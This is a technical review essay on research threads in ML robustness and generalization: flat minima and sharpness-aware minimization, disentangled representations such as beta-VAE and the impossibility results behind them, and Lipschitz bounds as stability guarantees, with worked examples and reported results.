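Another difficulty is that customers want systems that act. Bengio told Wiblin that the honest Predictor could be turned into an agent by asking it which action would probably achieve the user's goal without harm, and that similar mathematics would give similar guarantees. The 2026 theorem covers only the Predictor, and LawZero describes agents as current research.

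There are no results yet from a working system. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the theorem's assumptions. As of November 2026, its *Research* page listed three works: the 2025 proposal, a non-technical overview, and a study showing that existing language models can detect when someone has tampered with their activations. According to Wiblin, LawZero had raised about $35 million, and a full-scale version would cost billions.

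## Flat minima as the explanation of good generalization, 1997 to 2026

A network is at a *flat minimum* if its training loss stays low when its weights change a little, and at a *sharp minimum* if the loss rises steeply. *Flat Minima* (1997) argued that flat minima correspond to simple networks that are unlikely to overfit, that is, to fit accidents of the training examples that new examples don't share. Flatness then became a popular explanation of why large networks generalize at all, and researchers later linked it to robustness and other safety properties.

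### Fewer bits for a flat solution

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber made the original argument in a 1994 conference paper, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*. They observed that the weights at a sharp minimum must be specified to many digits, while many of the weights at a flat minimum can be rounded off.

Suppose a weight between −1 and 1 must lie within 0.0001 of its best value to keep the error tolerable. There are then about 10,000 values to distinguish, and naming one of them takes about 13 bits. If the weight may lie anywhere within 0.25 of its best value, four values are enough, which takes two bits. A network with 1,000 weights of the precise sort needs about 13,000 bits, and one with 1,000 loose weights needs 2,000. In general, if every weight $w_i$ can move by up to $\Delta w_i$ in either direction, all at the same time, without pushing the error above the tolerated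 level, the description length is

$$B = -\sum_i \log_2 \Delta w_i .$$

The argument then relies on the *minimum description length* principle, which is to choose the model that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the model and its errors. There are far fewer short descriptions than long ones, so a short description that fits many examples is less likely to fit them by chance.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber turned this into an algorithm by adding a multiple of $B$ to the training error, so that training favours weights that can change without raising the error much. In one test, networks had to learn from 200 noisy examples whether a point lies to the left or right of a line. The noise made an error rate of 9.27% unavoidable. Ten ordinary networks ended 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above that minimum, and ten networks trained with the new penalty ended at most 0.25 points above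 it. The method also beat three others at predicting the German stock index, by up to 63%, though one of the stock index tests had only 24 training examples.

The experiment changed flatness instead of just measuring it. But the penalty also switched off superfluous units, and making the network smaller might have been enough to improve its predictions.

### Large batches and sharp minima

The most influential evidence came more than two decades later, from research on a practical problem. Each training step estimates the gradient from a random sample of the training data, called a *batch*. Larger batches let more processors share the work, but engineers had noticed that the resulting networks did worse on new data. To find out why, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and with batches containing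 a tenth of the training set. They ran each experiment five times and trained until the loss stopped improving.

They measured sharpness by searching for the highest loss near the final weights:

$$\text{sharpness} = 100 \times \frac{\max_{w' \in C} L(w') - L(w)}{1 + L(w)}.$$

Here $L$ is the training loss and $C$ is a small box around the weights $w$, in which each weight $w_i$ can change by up to $0.001\,(|w_i| + 1)$. When the loss starts near zero, a sharpness of 205 means that moving the weights within $C$ can raise the loss to about 2, which is the loss of a network that gives the right answer a probability of 13%.

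| Data and network (Keskar and colleagues) | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| TIMIT speech recordings | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| CIFAR-10, shallow network | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| CIFAR-10, deep network | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| CIFAR-100, shallow network | 49.6% | 46.5% | 30 | 259 |
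| CIFAR-100, deep network | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

In all six cases, the large-batch network settled in a sharper minimum and was less accurate. Keskar and colleagues suggested that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of sharp minima, so they settle only in flat ones.

The increase in sharpness doesn't match the loss of accuracy, however. On MNIST, the large-batch network was about 170 times as sharp as the small-batch one and 0.2 percentage points less accurate. On CIFAR-100, the shallow large-batch network was only nine times as sharp but 3.1 points less accurate. Keskar and colleagues also narrowed the accuracy gap with several remedies, including data augmentation, but the minima stayed relatively sharp, which is hard to explain if sharpness caused the gap.

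A simpler explanation is that the large-batch networks were trained for too few steps. With 50,000 training images, one pass through the data takes 196 steps at a batch size of 256 but only ten at 5,000. Hoffer and colleagues pursued this idea in *Train longer, generalize better* (2017). They traced the gap to the small number of steps and closed it completely by adjusting that number, according to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021). The survey also describes work by Goyal and colleagues, who trained on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images and lost no accuracy. They increased the step size in proportion to the batch size and used smaller steps at the start of training. These results show that networks trained with large batches need not generalize badly, but they don't refute the link between flatness and generalization, because longer training may itself lead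 to flatter minima.

### The rescaling objection

A more basic problem is that two settings of the weights can compute exactly the same function and differ enormously in sharpness. Take a network with one ReLU unit between two weights, $w_1$ going in and $w_2$ coming out. If the input is 1, the right output is 1 and $w_1$ is positive, half the squared error is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2 .$$

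Every pair of weights whose product is 1 is a perfect minimum. The pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every possible input, so they generalize equally well. To compare their sharpness, collect the second derivatives of the loss in a matrix, the *Hessian*. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction. At any minimum of this loss,

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & 1 \\ 1 & w_1^2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda_{\max} = w_1^2 + w_2^2 .$$

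The largest curvature is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). Adding 0.1 to $w_2$ raises the loss to only 0.005 at the first point but to 0.5 at the second.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved that the trick works for ReLU networks in general. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so anyone can scale up one layer's weights, scale down the next layer's to match, and leave the function unchanged. They went through the common definitions of flatness one by one:

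- **The volume of the low-loss region around a minimum.** Every minimum has infinite volume, so all are equally flat. In the example, the valley of good weights runs on forever along the curve $w_1 w_2 = 1$.
- **The curvature.** Rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian as large as one likes, and in deep networks it can do the same to many eigenvalues at once.
- **The highest loss nearby, as Keskar and colleagues measured it.** Rescaling can shrink one layer until the permitted change is enough to set all its weights to zero. The network then gives the same output for every input, and the loss is high.

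Keskar and colleagues had also measured sharpness by searching for the highest loss in only 100 random directions, and had again found the large-batch networks sharper. Dinh and colleagues could not show that rescaling inflates this measure. But they found another way to change it in networks that use *weight normalization*, a common technique that stores the length and direction of each weight vector separately. In these networks, the vector that records the direction can have any length, and making it longer flattens the loss without limit, so a bad network can look as flat as a good one.

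The objection refutes the claim that good generalization requires flatness. It doesn't show that ordinary training ever reaches a point like (10, 0.1), so flatness and generalization could still be correlated among the networks people actually train.

### Measures that rescaling does not change

One reply is to repair the measure. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, multiplied the largest curvature of each layer by the squared length of its weight vector:

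$$\kappa_l = \lVert w_l \rVert^2 \, \lambda_{\max}(H_l),$$

where $H_l$ contains only the second derivatives for layer $l$. In the example, the first layer scores $1 \times 1 = 1$ at (1, 1) and $100 \times 0.01 = 1$ at (10, 0.1). Scaling a layer up lowers its curvature by exactly the factor by which its squared length grows.

The idea was tested on a small image classifier, using 16 combinations of batch size and starting weights with nine runs each. A measure based on the sum of the eigenvalues had a correlation of 0.91 with the generalization gap. Randomly rescaling the layers left this correlation unchanged but made the correlation for the plain Hessian measures very weak.

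This corrects for rescaling a whole layer but not for rescaling a single unit. Suppose a network has two hidden units, all its incoming and outgoing weights are 1, and the right output is 2. The first layer's score is $2 \times 2 = 4$. Multiplying one unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged but raises the score to $101 \times 1.01$, or about 102. In an appendix, Petzka and colleagues fixed this by computing a separate score for each unit, which in this example is 1 for both units before and after the change.

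A newer measure of sharpness is meant to stay the same under any smooth change of the weights that preserves the function. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, define sharpness as the sum of the diagonal entries of $G^{-1}H$. Here $G$ is the *Fisher information matrix*, which measures how quickly the network's predicted probabilities change as each weight changes, so their sharpness measures curvature relative to changes in the predictions. They report that it tracked generalization on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in ways that ordinary sharpness did not.

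The proof assumes that $G$ is invertible, which requires every small change of the weights to alter the predictions. Rescaling a ReLU network doesn't alter its predictions, and Dinh and colleagues had already noted that this makes the matrix singular. The proof therefore doesn't cover the networks that prompted the objection. Ahmed and colleagues used a simplified, invertible version of $G$ in their experiments, but they acknowledge that it is only approximately invariant.

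### Comparisons across thousands of networks

Invariance makes flatness a possible explanation of generalization, but how good an explanation it is depends on how well it predicts generalization. Jiang and colleagues compared more than 40 measures on networks trained to about the same loss, varying seven training settings with three choices for each. Sharpness measures predicted generalization best overall.

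The most successful sharpness measure that Jiang and colleagues highlight is based on the worst change to the weights when each weight can move in proportion to its size. This also solves the rescaling problem. In the example above, raising both weights by 10% gives an output of 1.21 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The measure's rank correlation with the generalization gap was 0.48 across all networks and 0.52 when only one setting varied at a time. Without the adjustment for size, both figures were 0.40. The number of weights, a traditional measure of complexity, had a negative correlation. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues added random noise of about two percentage points to the true gap. This noisy version had a correlation of 0.49 when one setting varied at a time, so the best sharpness measure predicted the gap about as well on that test.

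But the correlation varied widely around the average. It was 0.82 when depth changed, 0.57 when batch size changed and 0.15 when the rate of dropout (randomly switching off activations during training) changed. For the unadjusted measure, the correlation when dropout changed was −0.36. More dropout usually improved generalization but tended to make the minima sharper.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to averaging. They argued that a theory that explains generalization should hold in every setting it is supposed to cover. They tested 24 measures on thousands of networks, trained on CIFAR-10 or on photographs of house numbers. Each test compared two configurations that differed in one respect, such as three layers against four, and checked across 100 pairs of runs whether the measure correctly predicted which one generalized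 better. Each measure was wrong every time in at least one comparison. One flatness measure did well when the number of layers rose from three to four but failed completely when it rose from four to five.

A measure can fail this harsh standard and still be useful. Flatness measures did well on average in both studies, and when that particular measure failed as depth changed, it was almost always on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly. Still, if flatness were the cause of good generalization, adding a layer should not consistently reverse the relationship between them.

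Dziugaite and colleagues give a simple example of a measure that predicts low error without causing it. A support vector machine separates two classes with a flat boundary, and a proven bound on its error depends on the length of its weight vector. Yet doubling the vector changes none of the machine's decisions. The vector's length after training reflects how widely the two classes are separated, and the wide separation keeps the error low. Sharpness could similarly be a by-product of whatever makes a network generalize well.

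Later evidence from modern networks was less favourable. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) cites a 2023 study by Andriushchenko and colleagues, which found that sharpness may not correlate strongly with test accuracy across a collection of modern architectures and settings. This was partly because some sharp models generalized well in practice.

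### Training for flatness

If flatness helps, it makes sense to train for it directly. Foret, Kleiner, Mobahi and Neyshabur proposed a way to do this in 2020, called *sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM). Mobahi and Neyshabur had also worked on the comparison by Jiang and colleagues. Each update has two steps:

1. Compute the gradient and move the weights a short distance $\rho$ uphill, to approximately the worst point nearby.
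2. Compute the gradient again at that point, return to the original weights, and use this second gradient for an ordinary downhill step.

With step size $\eta$, the update is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla L\!\left(w + \rho\, \frac{\nabla L(w)}{\lVert \nabla L(w) \rVert}\right).$$

SAM needs two gradients instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation. In the two-weight example, the highest loss within a distance of 0.1 is about 0.01 at (1, 1) and 0.5 at (10, 0.1), so SAM would favour the first point. Moving there would not change accuracy, because both points give the same function. SAM can improve accuracy only by leading training to a different function.

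Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) often improves accuracy. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained networks with and without SAM from the same random starts, with the data in the same order. SAM raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, from 72.0% to 79.4%. When training already included data augmentation, the gain was smaller, from 88.6% to 90.8% on CIFAR-10 and less than one point on CIFAR-100.

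Wen and colleagues examined whether flatness is the reason for such gains, using a problem simple enough for proofs. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each 1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the first two. They used two-layer networks and measured sharpness by the sum of the eigenvalues of the Hessian. Small changes in design led to three different outcomes.

In a plain network, all the flattest solutions generalize if the number of training examples is somewhat larger than $d$. SAM found such a solution from 100 examples with $d = 30$. With a simplified form of *batch normalization*, which rescales each unit's activations using the whole training set, the solution was also easy to interpret, because the largest units responded almost entirely to the first two numbers.

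When the first layer has biases, a network can be as flat as any perfect fit to the training set can be and still fail to generalize. A *bias* is an adjustable constant that a unit adds to its sum before applying the ReLU rule. Biases let a unit respond to a single training example and ignore all others, so a network can memorize the training set with one unit per example. With 100 examples and $d = 30$, this network gets 100 of about 1.07 billion possible inputs right and all the others wrong. Another solution, exactly as flat, gets every input right. In the experiments, SAM did not find a solution that generalized.

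**SAM can find a good solution even when flatness is not enough.** With a simplified form of *layer normalization*, which rescales all the activations for one input together, some of the flattest solutions again generalize badly. Wen and colleagues expected SAM to fail in this case, but it found a solution that generalizes well. Since flatness doesn't separate the good solutions from the bad ones here, something else about SAM must have made the difference, but they leave open what it was.

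Although these are toy networks, they refute the general claim that the flattest solutions generalize. They also make SAM's success in practice weak evidence for the theory behind it.

### From generalization to safety

Several groups extended the claim beyond accuracy on ordinary test data. As Mason-Williams et al. recount, Stutz et al. (2021) related flatness to adversarial robustness, Cha et al. (2021) sought flat minima to make models work better on data from new domains, and Lee and Yoon (2025) linked flatness to the robustness of reinforcement learning agents.

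Mason-Williams and colleagues then tested whether models at flatter minima are more reliable. They compared plain training with several common improvements, using ten matched runs for each. They measured accuracy, expected calibration error, and accuracy on artificially corrupted pictures, a form of distribution shift. Their sharpness measures included the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness, a later measure by Petzka and colleagues. Rescaling whole layers changes neither measure. Higher values of both mean a sharper minimum, despite the name "relative flatness." The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with calibration error in percentage points. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights.

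| Training (Mason-Williams and colleagues) | Test accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on corrupted pictures | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.0% | 18.6 | 58.6% | 0.03 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 17.4 | 58.6% | 0.07 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 10.8 | 66.3% | 0.11 | 75 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 7.7 | 68.8% | 3.9 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 1.4 | 71.4% | 5.6 | 4,971 |

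The flattest networks were the worst on every measure. The best were more than 100 times as sharp, and even SAM, which is supposed to find flat minima, made networks sharper. Two-dimensional plots of the loss, a popular way to illustrate flatness, often showed the opposite, with wider valleys for the improved networks, but such plots cover only two directions out of millions.

Mason-Williams and colleagues attribute this to the function that a network has to learn. In a small experiment, they trained networks to separate two rings of points and moved the rings closer together. Every network still classified all the test points correctly, but sharpness rose as the gap narrowed. A sharp minimum can therefore result from a boundary that has to be precise, not only from memorization.

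Part of the plain networks' extra flatness may simply be a sign of overconfidence, which would also fit their poor calibration. For a choice between two answers, the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the right answer. This is 0.09 when $p$ is 90% and 0.0001 when it is 99.99%, so a network that is almost certain about every training example tends to look flat. The plain networks got nearly all their training pictures right, while those with augmentation and SAM got about 98% right, so the two groups had probably not reached the same training loss. Jiang and colleagues stopped their networks at a common loss because differences in it can distort the comparison.

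Increasing sharpness does not guarantee reliability either. Weight decay roughly doubled both measures of sharpness but brought almost no benefit. Accuracy reached 83.5% when the researchers increased SAM's distance $\rho$ to 0.25, but fell to 62.9% at 0.5, while the Fisher–Rao norm kept rising. At a very small $\rho$, the networks were flatter than the plain ones and performed slightly better. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, SAM alone improved accuracy and calibration while slightly lowering the Fisher–Rao norm.

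The study also suggests why earlier researchers could find the opposite. Among the networks without any of the improvements, flatter ones did have smaller generalization gaps, but across training methods, the better networks were usually sharper. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are compared. Some recent evidence does favour flatness. Mason-Williams and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Han and colleagues on networks that first memorize their training data and much later begin to generalize. Preventing those networks from becoming flatter held back generalization, which is more direct evidence that flatness plays a causal role than a correlation would be.

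Corrupted pictures test average robustness, which is different from robustness to adversarial examples. Flatness is plausibly linked to the latter because, in a network's first layer, a small change to the input has the same effect as some small change to the weights. But flatness concerns one change to the weights that applies to all examples, while an attacker chooses a separate change for each picture, so a network could be stable under the first and still be fooled by the second. Flatness may correlate with adversarial robustness in some experiments, but it can't replace testing against attacks.

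The argument is different again for *unlearning*, which means training a model to lose some knowledge or skill, such as how to make a weapon. A little further training may bring the skill back. If the model sits in a flat region where the skill stays absent under small changes to the weights, further training should have to change the weights more to restore it. The rescaling objection is weaker here because further training acts on the weights, whereas generalization depends only on the function the network computes. Two networks with identical behaviour can therefore differ in how quickly they relearn the skill. The protection still extends only as far as the flat region. Someone who has a copy of the weights can take larger steps, or rescale the layers first so that small steps have large effects.

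## Disentangled representations and the benefits expected of them, 2013 to 2021

Unlike flatness, which is a property of a network's weights, disentanglement is a property of its activations, the internal code into which the network turns an input. In a picture of a small red apple, features such as shape, colour, size and position can vary independently. Researchers call these *factors of variation*. In a *disentangled representation*, changing one factor, such as colour, changes only one coordinate of the code, whereas in an entangled representation it changes many.

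Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, argued that a representation that separates an image's lighting, objects and materials would be much more robust to the variation in natural data. The review recommended separating as many factors as possible and discarding little, rather than training a network to ignore whatever one task doesn't need, because engineers rarely know in advance what later tasks will need. Since different tasks depend on overlapping sets of factors, one representation could serve many of them. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) went further, stating that researchers who could separate the factors "would have almost solved the learning problem".

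Later papers claimed that disentangled representations would also be easier for people to interpret, reduce the need for labelled examples, work for new combinations of familiar factors and lead to fairer treatment of groups.

### How β-VAE works

The best-known attempt to learn such codes without labels is due to Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*. They started from the *variational autoencoder* (VAE), which consists of two networks. The encoder turns a picture $x$ into a code $z$ of perhaps ten numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the picture from the code. For each coordinate the encoder gives a mean and a spread instead of an exact number, and the decoder receives a random draw from that bell curve. Training maximizes

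$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\bigl[\log p(x\mid z)\bigr] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. It is the average log probability that the decoder gives to the original picture, using codes drawn from the encoder's distribution $q(z \mid x)$. The second term penalizes the distance between that distribution and a fixed prior $p(z)$, in which every coordinate is an independent bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. For one coordinate with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the distance is

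$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\bigr).$$

A coordinate that always has mean 0 and spread 1 carries no information and adds nothing to the penalty. In an ordinary VAE, where $\beta = 1$, a coordinate that has mean 2 and spread 0.1 for a given input adds about 3.8. At $\beta = 4$ it adds about 15, so it is worth using only if it improves the reconstruction by more than that.

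Averaged over all pictures, the penalty is the amount of information the code carries about the picture plus the distance between the overall distribution of codes and the prior. A large $\beta$ therefore limits the information in the code and pushes its coordinates toward independence. Higgins and colleagues hypothesized that the most efficient code under both constraints would give each independent factor its own coordinate.

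Higgins and colleagues tested β-VAE on dSprites, a set of 737,280 computer-drawn hearts, ovals and squares that covers every combination of shape, size, rotation and position. Their measure of disentanglement uses pairs of pictures that share one factor and differ at random in the others. A simple classifier predicts the shared factor from how much each coordinate of the representation differs within the pairs. Its accuracy was 99.2% with β-VAE, 61.6% with an ordinary VAE and 45.8% with raw pixels.

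However, a high $\beta$ often blurred the reconstructions and lost factors that affect few pixels, and too high a value entangled the code again. Higgins and colleagues recommended choosing $\beta$ either by using some labels or by inspecting the pictures by eye, so a person still had to recognize the right answer.

### Why pictures alone cannot identify the factors

Independent coordinates need not match the true factors. Suppose that size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$ vary independently, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

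$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The joint density of the original factors is $\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$, which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation preserves that distance, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent bell curves with mean 0 and spread 1. But raising the size by one unit now changes both coordinates by 0.71. A decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same pictures from $u$ as the original decoder produces from $z$, with the same frequencies. An algorithm given only the pictures therefore cannot determine which code is the disentangled one. Almost any other angle would also work, so there are infinitely many entangled alternatives.

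Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the same problem arises for any two or more independent factors with a probability density. For factors spread evenly over a square, rotation alone doesn't work because the rotated square covers a different region, but one can stretch each factor until it follows a bell curve, rotate, and then undo the stretching. Hyvärinen and Pajunen had already obtained similar results in 1999, long before hopes for disentanglement peaked.

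Under the theorem, β-VAE can still succeed on dSprites, but only if assumptions built into the method happen to suit the data. For example, its encoder gives each coordinate its own spread, which can favour some rotations over others. Experiments are needed to test whether such accidental preferences reliably lead the method to the true factors.

### More than 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues trained six methods, including β-VAE, on seven datasets, using six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each method (a seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights). They scored the more than 12,000 models with six measures of disentanglement. An extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), added a seventh measure and photographs of a robot arm, which brought the total to over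 14,000 models.

The random seed affected scores about as much as the choice of method did. On average, the method explained 37% of the variation in scores, the method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. A poor setting often scored higher than a good one when it was run with a luckier seed.

Users had no reliable way to identify the runs that happened to turn out well without labels. Every measure of disentanglement in the study requires the true factors, which an unsupervised method is not supposed to need, and quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, predicted disentanglement poorly. Settings chosen on one dataset with one measure did at least as well as a random choice 81.9% of the time on the same dataset and measure, but only 52.7% when both changed.

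The measures also captured different properties. Two models in the extended study looked about equally disentangled to the eye, but one measure scored them 0.66 and 0.33, while another scored them 0.77 and 0.94, reversing their order. The first measure penalizes a factor that is spread over several coordinates, and the second penalizes a coordinate that mixes several factors. For example, β-VAE's code for dSprites used two coordinates for rotation, roughly the sine and cosine of the angle. The first measure penalizes this, although it is a sensible way to represent an angle.

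Finally, Locatello and colleagues tested the claim that disentangled codes need fewer labelled examples. They trained classifiers to read the factors from each code and divided the accuracy after 100 examples by the accuracy after 10,000. Higher disentanglement scores didn't reliably correlate with higher ratios, though one dataset showed some sign of it. More disentangled codes did give higher accuracy on some datasets, but the scores may partly measure how much information a code contains. The researchers also warned that the methods they tested had rarely produced well-disentangled codes, so better-disentangled codes might show a benefit.

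### Fairness and visual puzzles

Two studies from 2019 found benefits in tasks that depend more on how a representation is organized. In *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019) asked whether predictions about one factor vary with a second, sensitive factor that should be irrelevant. They measured unfairness as the average difference between predictions for all pictures and predictions for pictures with a particular value of the sensitive factor.

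Even the best possible predictor can be unfair in this sense. Suppose two unrelated yes-or-no factors, each equally likely to be yes or no, affect a picture only through their sum. A sum of 0 or 2 reveals both factors, but with a sum of 1 the predictor has to guess. It will predict "yes" for the target factor in 25% of the pictures where the sensitive factor is "no" and in 75% of those where it is "yes". Each rate differs from the overall rate of 50% by 25 percentage points, so the unfairness is 25%. No code can fix this, because the picture lacks the necessary information. But if the information is present and mixed up, a disentangled code lets a predictor use the target's coordinate and ignore the sensitive one.

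The team trained more than 90,000 predictors on the codes of 12,600 models from the earlier study. Unfairness reached 15% to 25% on five of the seven datasets. Higher scores on five of the six disentanglement measures were consistently correlated with lower unfairness. The correlation was weaker among codes that allowed equally accurate predictions, and it disappeared or reversed for some measures on two datasets. A user who can't observe the sensitive factor could pick the most accurate predictor, which was fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2% of the time.

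Locatello and colleagues cautioned that the relationship might differ in another collection of models. Their sensitive factors were properties of drawn or photographed objects, and they assumed that the sensitive factor and the target were independent. In lending or hiring, the two are often correlated, and separating them in the representation doesn't settle how to treat that correlation fairly.

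The other study, *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019), used puzzles like those in intelligence tests. A three-by-three grid of pictures follows a rule, such as "the colour stays the same along each row", and the solver must choose the missing picture from six candidates. The researchers trained 360 encoders and then 3,600 puzzle solvers on the encoders' codes. Early in training, solvers with more disentangled codes were clearly more accurate, and disentanglement predicted accuracy much better than reconstruction error did.

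By the end of training, at 100,000 steps, that strong correlation had disappeared, and reconstruction error was the better predictor. Evidently, a network can perform well with an entangled code if it trains for long enough. "Few examples" is also a relative term here, because the benefit was clearest up to 20,000 steps of 32 new puzzles each, or 640,000 puzzles. The choice of measure mattered again, since two of the five measures correlated only weakly with accuracy even early in training. Van Steenkiste and colleagues concluded that researchers don't yet fully understand what makes one code better than another for learning.

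Both studies compared models that already differed in many ways, so they are stronger evidence of an association than of a cause. None of these large studies tested whether people understand disentangled representations better, although interpretability was one of the original promised benefits and the one most relevant to safety.

### Learning from pairs of pictures

The impossibility theorem applies to unrelated pictures seen one at a time, but in video most things stay the same from one moment to the next. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, showed that pairs of pictures with some factors in common can be enough to learn a disentangled representation.

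In the example of size and brightness, suppose the two pictures differ only in size. Only one coordinate of the disentangled code changes, but both coordinates of the rotated code do. A method that requires some coordinates to stay fixed can therefore rule out the rotated code. The theorem requires knowing how many factors changed, but not which ones. It also assumes unlimited data, continuous factors, a smooth and reversible relation between factors and pictures, and enough variety across pairs in which factors stay the same.

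The practical method even estimates the number of changes. It encodes both pictures, measures how much each coordinate differs, and sets a threshold halfway between the smallest and largest differences. If the differences are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 3.0, the threshold is 1.55. The method then averages each of the first three coordinates across the two pictures, so that both pictures share the same values, and lets the fourth differ.

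In a comparison of 6,000 such models with 9,000 unsupervised ones on five datasets, the paired models were clearly more disentangled. They mostly did best at $\beta = 1$, without the extra penalty that defines β-VAE. Researchers could also identify the good models by their training loss, which requires no labels, and this solved much of the selection problem. Models with a low loss tended to give fairer predictions and to learn the visual puzzles from fewer examples.

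Disentangled representations also helped under one kind of distribution shift. For example, a classifier might learn shapes from red objects only and then have to recognize them in every other colour. More disentangled representations tended to give higher accuracy on this test, though accuracy was still lower than on ordinary test data. However, the encoder had an advantage because its own training pictures included all the colours.

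The pairs in these experiments came from datasets with known factors, and the researchers controlled which factors changed. Pairs from real video may be less useful, for instance if two factors always change together. Locatello and colleagues called for tests on real data whose factors nobody has recorded.

### New combinations, and what researchers kept

Pairs made disentangled codes easier to find, but the codes did not reliably help with new combinations of familiar factors, which was one of the main promised benefits. In *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023), classifiers using β-VAE codes recognized the shape in 82% of ordinary dSprites test pictures but in none of those with new combinations. Guessing would have been right a third of the time, so the classifiers had probably learned that certain shapes and sizes don't go together. On the robot-arm photographs, accuracy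 for shape fell only from 91% to 89%, but accuracy for size fell from 77% to 4%.

*Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) cites two studies in which the disentanglement of VAE codes was uncorrelated, or even negatively correlated, with success on new combinations of factors. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) offers the explanation that even when a network receives perfectly separated factors, its later layers can mix them again by memorizing the training examples. A disentangled code therefore allows the rest of the network to treat the factors separately but does not ensure that it will. In August 2026, *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* still described the relationship between disentanglement and generalization to new combinations as unclear.

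Researchers kept several parts of the programme after the impossibility theorem. They returned to methods with some form of supervision and stated their assumptions more explicitly. Locatello and colleagues released their code and more than 10,000 trained models so that others could test new methods against the same baselines. Researchers studying superposition and sparse autoencoders later took up the hope of reading a network one factor at a time, looking for directions in the activations instead of single coordinates.

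## Lipschitz bounds as a guarantee of stable behaviour, 2013 to 2026

The 2013 paper that reported adversarial examples also proposed a way to rule them out. Szegedy and colleagues calculated how much each layer of an image classifier can magnify a change in its input. They pointed out that if these figures were small enough, no adversarial examples could exist, and suggested penalizing each layer's figure during training.

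The *Lipschitz constant* of a function $f$ is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change. Formally, it is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$. The double bars usually stand for Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. For a function of one number, $L$ is the steepest slope, so $3x$ has a constant of 3, while $x^2$ has none because its slope grows without limit.

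Researchers soon hoped that Lipschitz bounds would help with more than adversarial examples. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) links high sensitivity to adversarial examples, training runs that break down, and overfitting. Other researchers expected a bounded Lipschitz constant to make a network's gradients easier to interpret, or to help it detect inputs far from the training data.

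### Why the layers' bounds multiply

If one layer magnifies changes by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together magnify them by at most 6. In general,

$$\lVert f_2(f_1(x)) - f_2(f_1(x')) \rVert \le L_2\,\lVert f_1(x) - f_1(x') \rVert \le L_2 L_1\,\lVert x - x' \rVert ,$$

and the same step works for any number of layers. The constant of a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights is the matrix's *spectral norm*, the most it can stretch any vector. The ReLU rule never magnifies a change, so it adds nothing to the bound.

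Szegedy and colleagues found Lipschitz bounds between 2.75 and 11 for the eight layers of AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier. The product of these bounds is about 793,000. The researchers warned that a large bound leaves adversarial examples possible but doesn't show that they exist.

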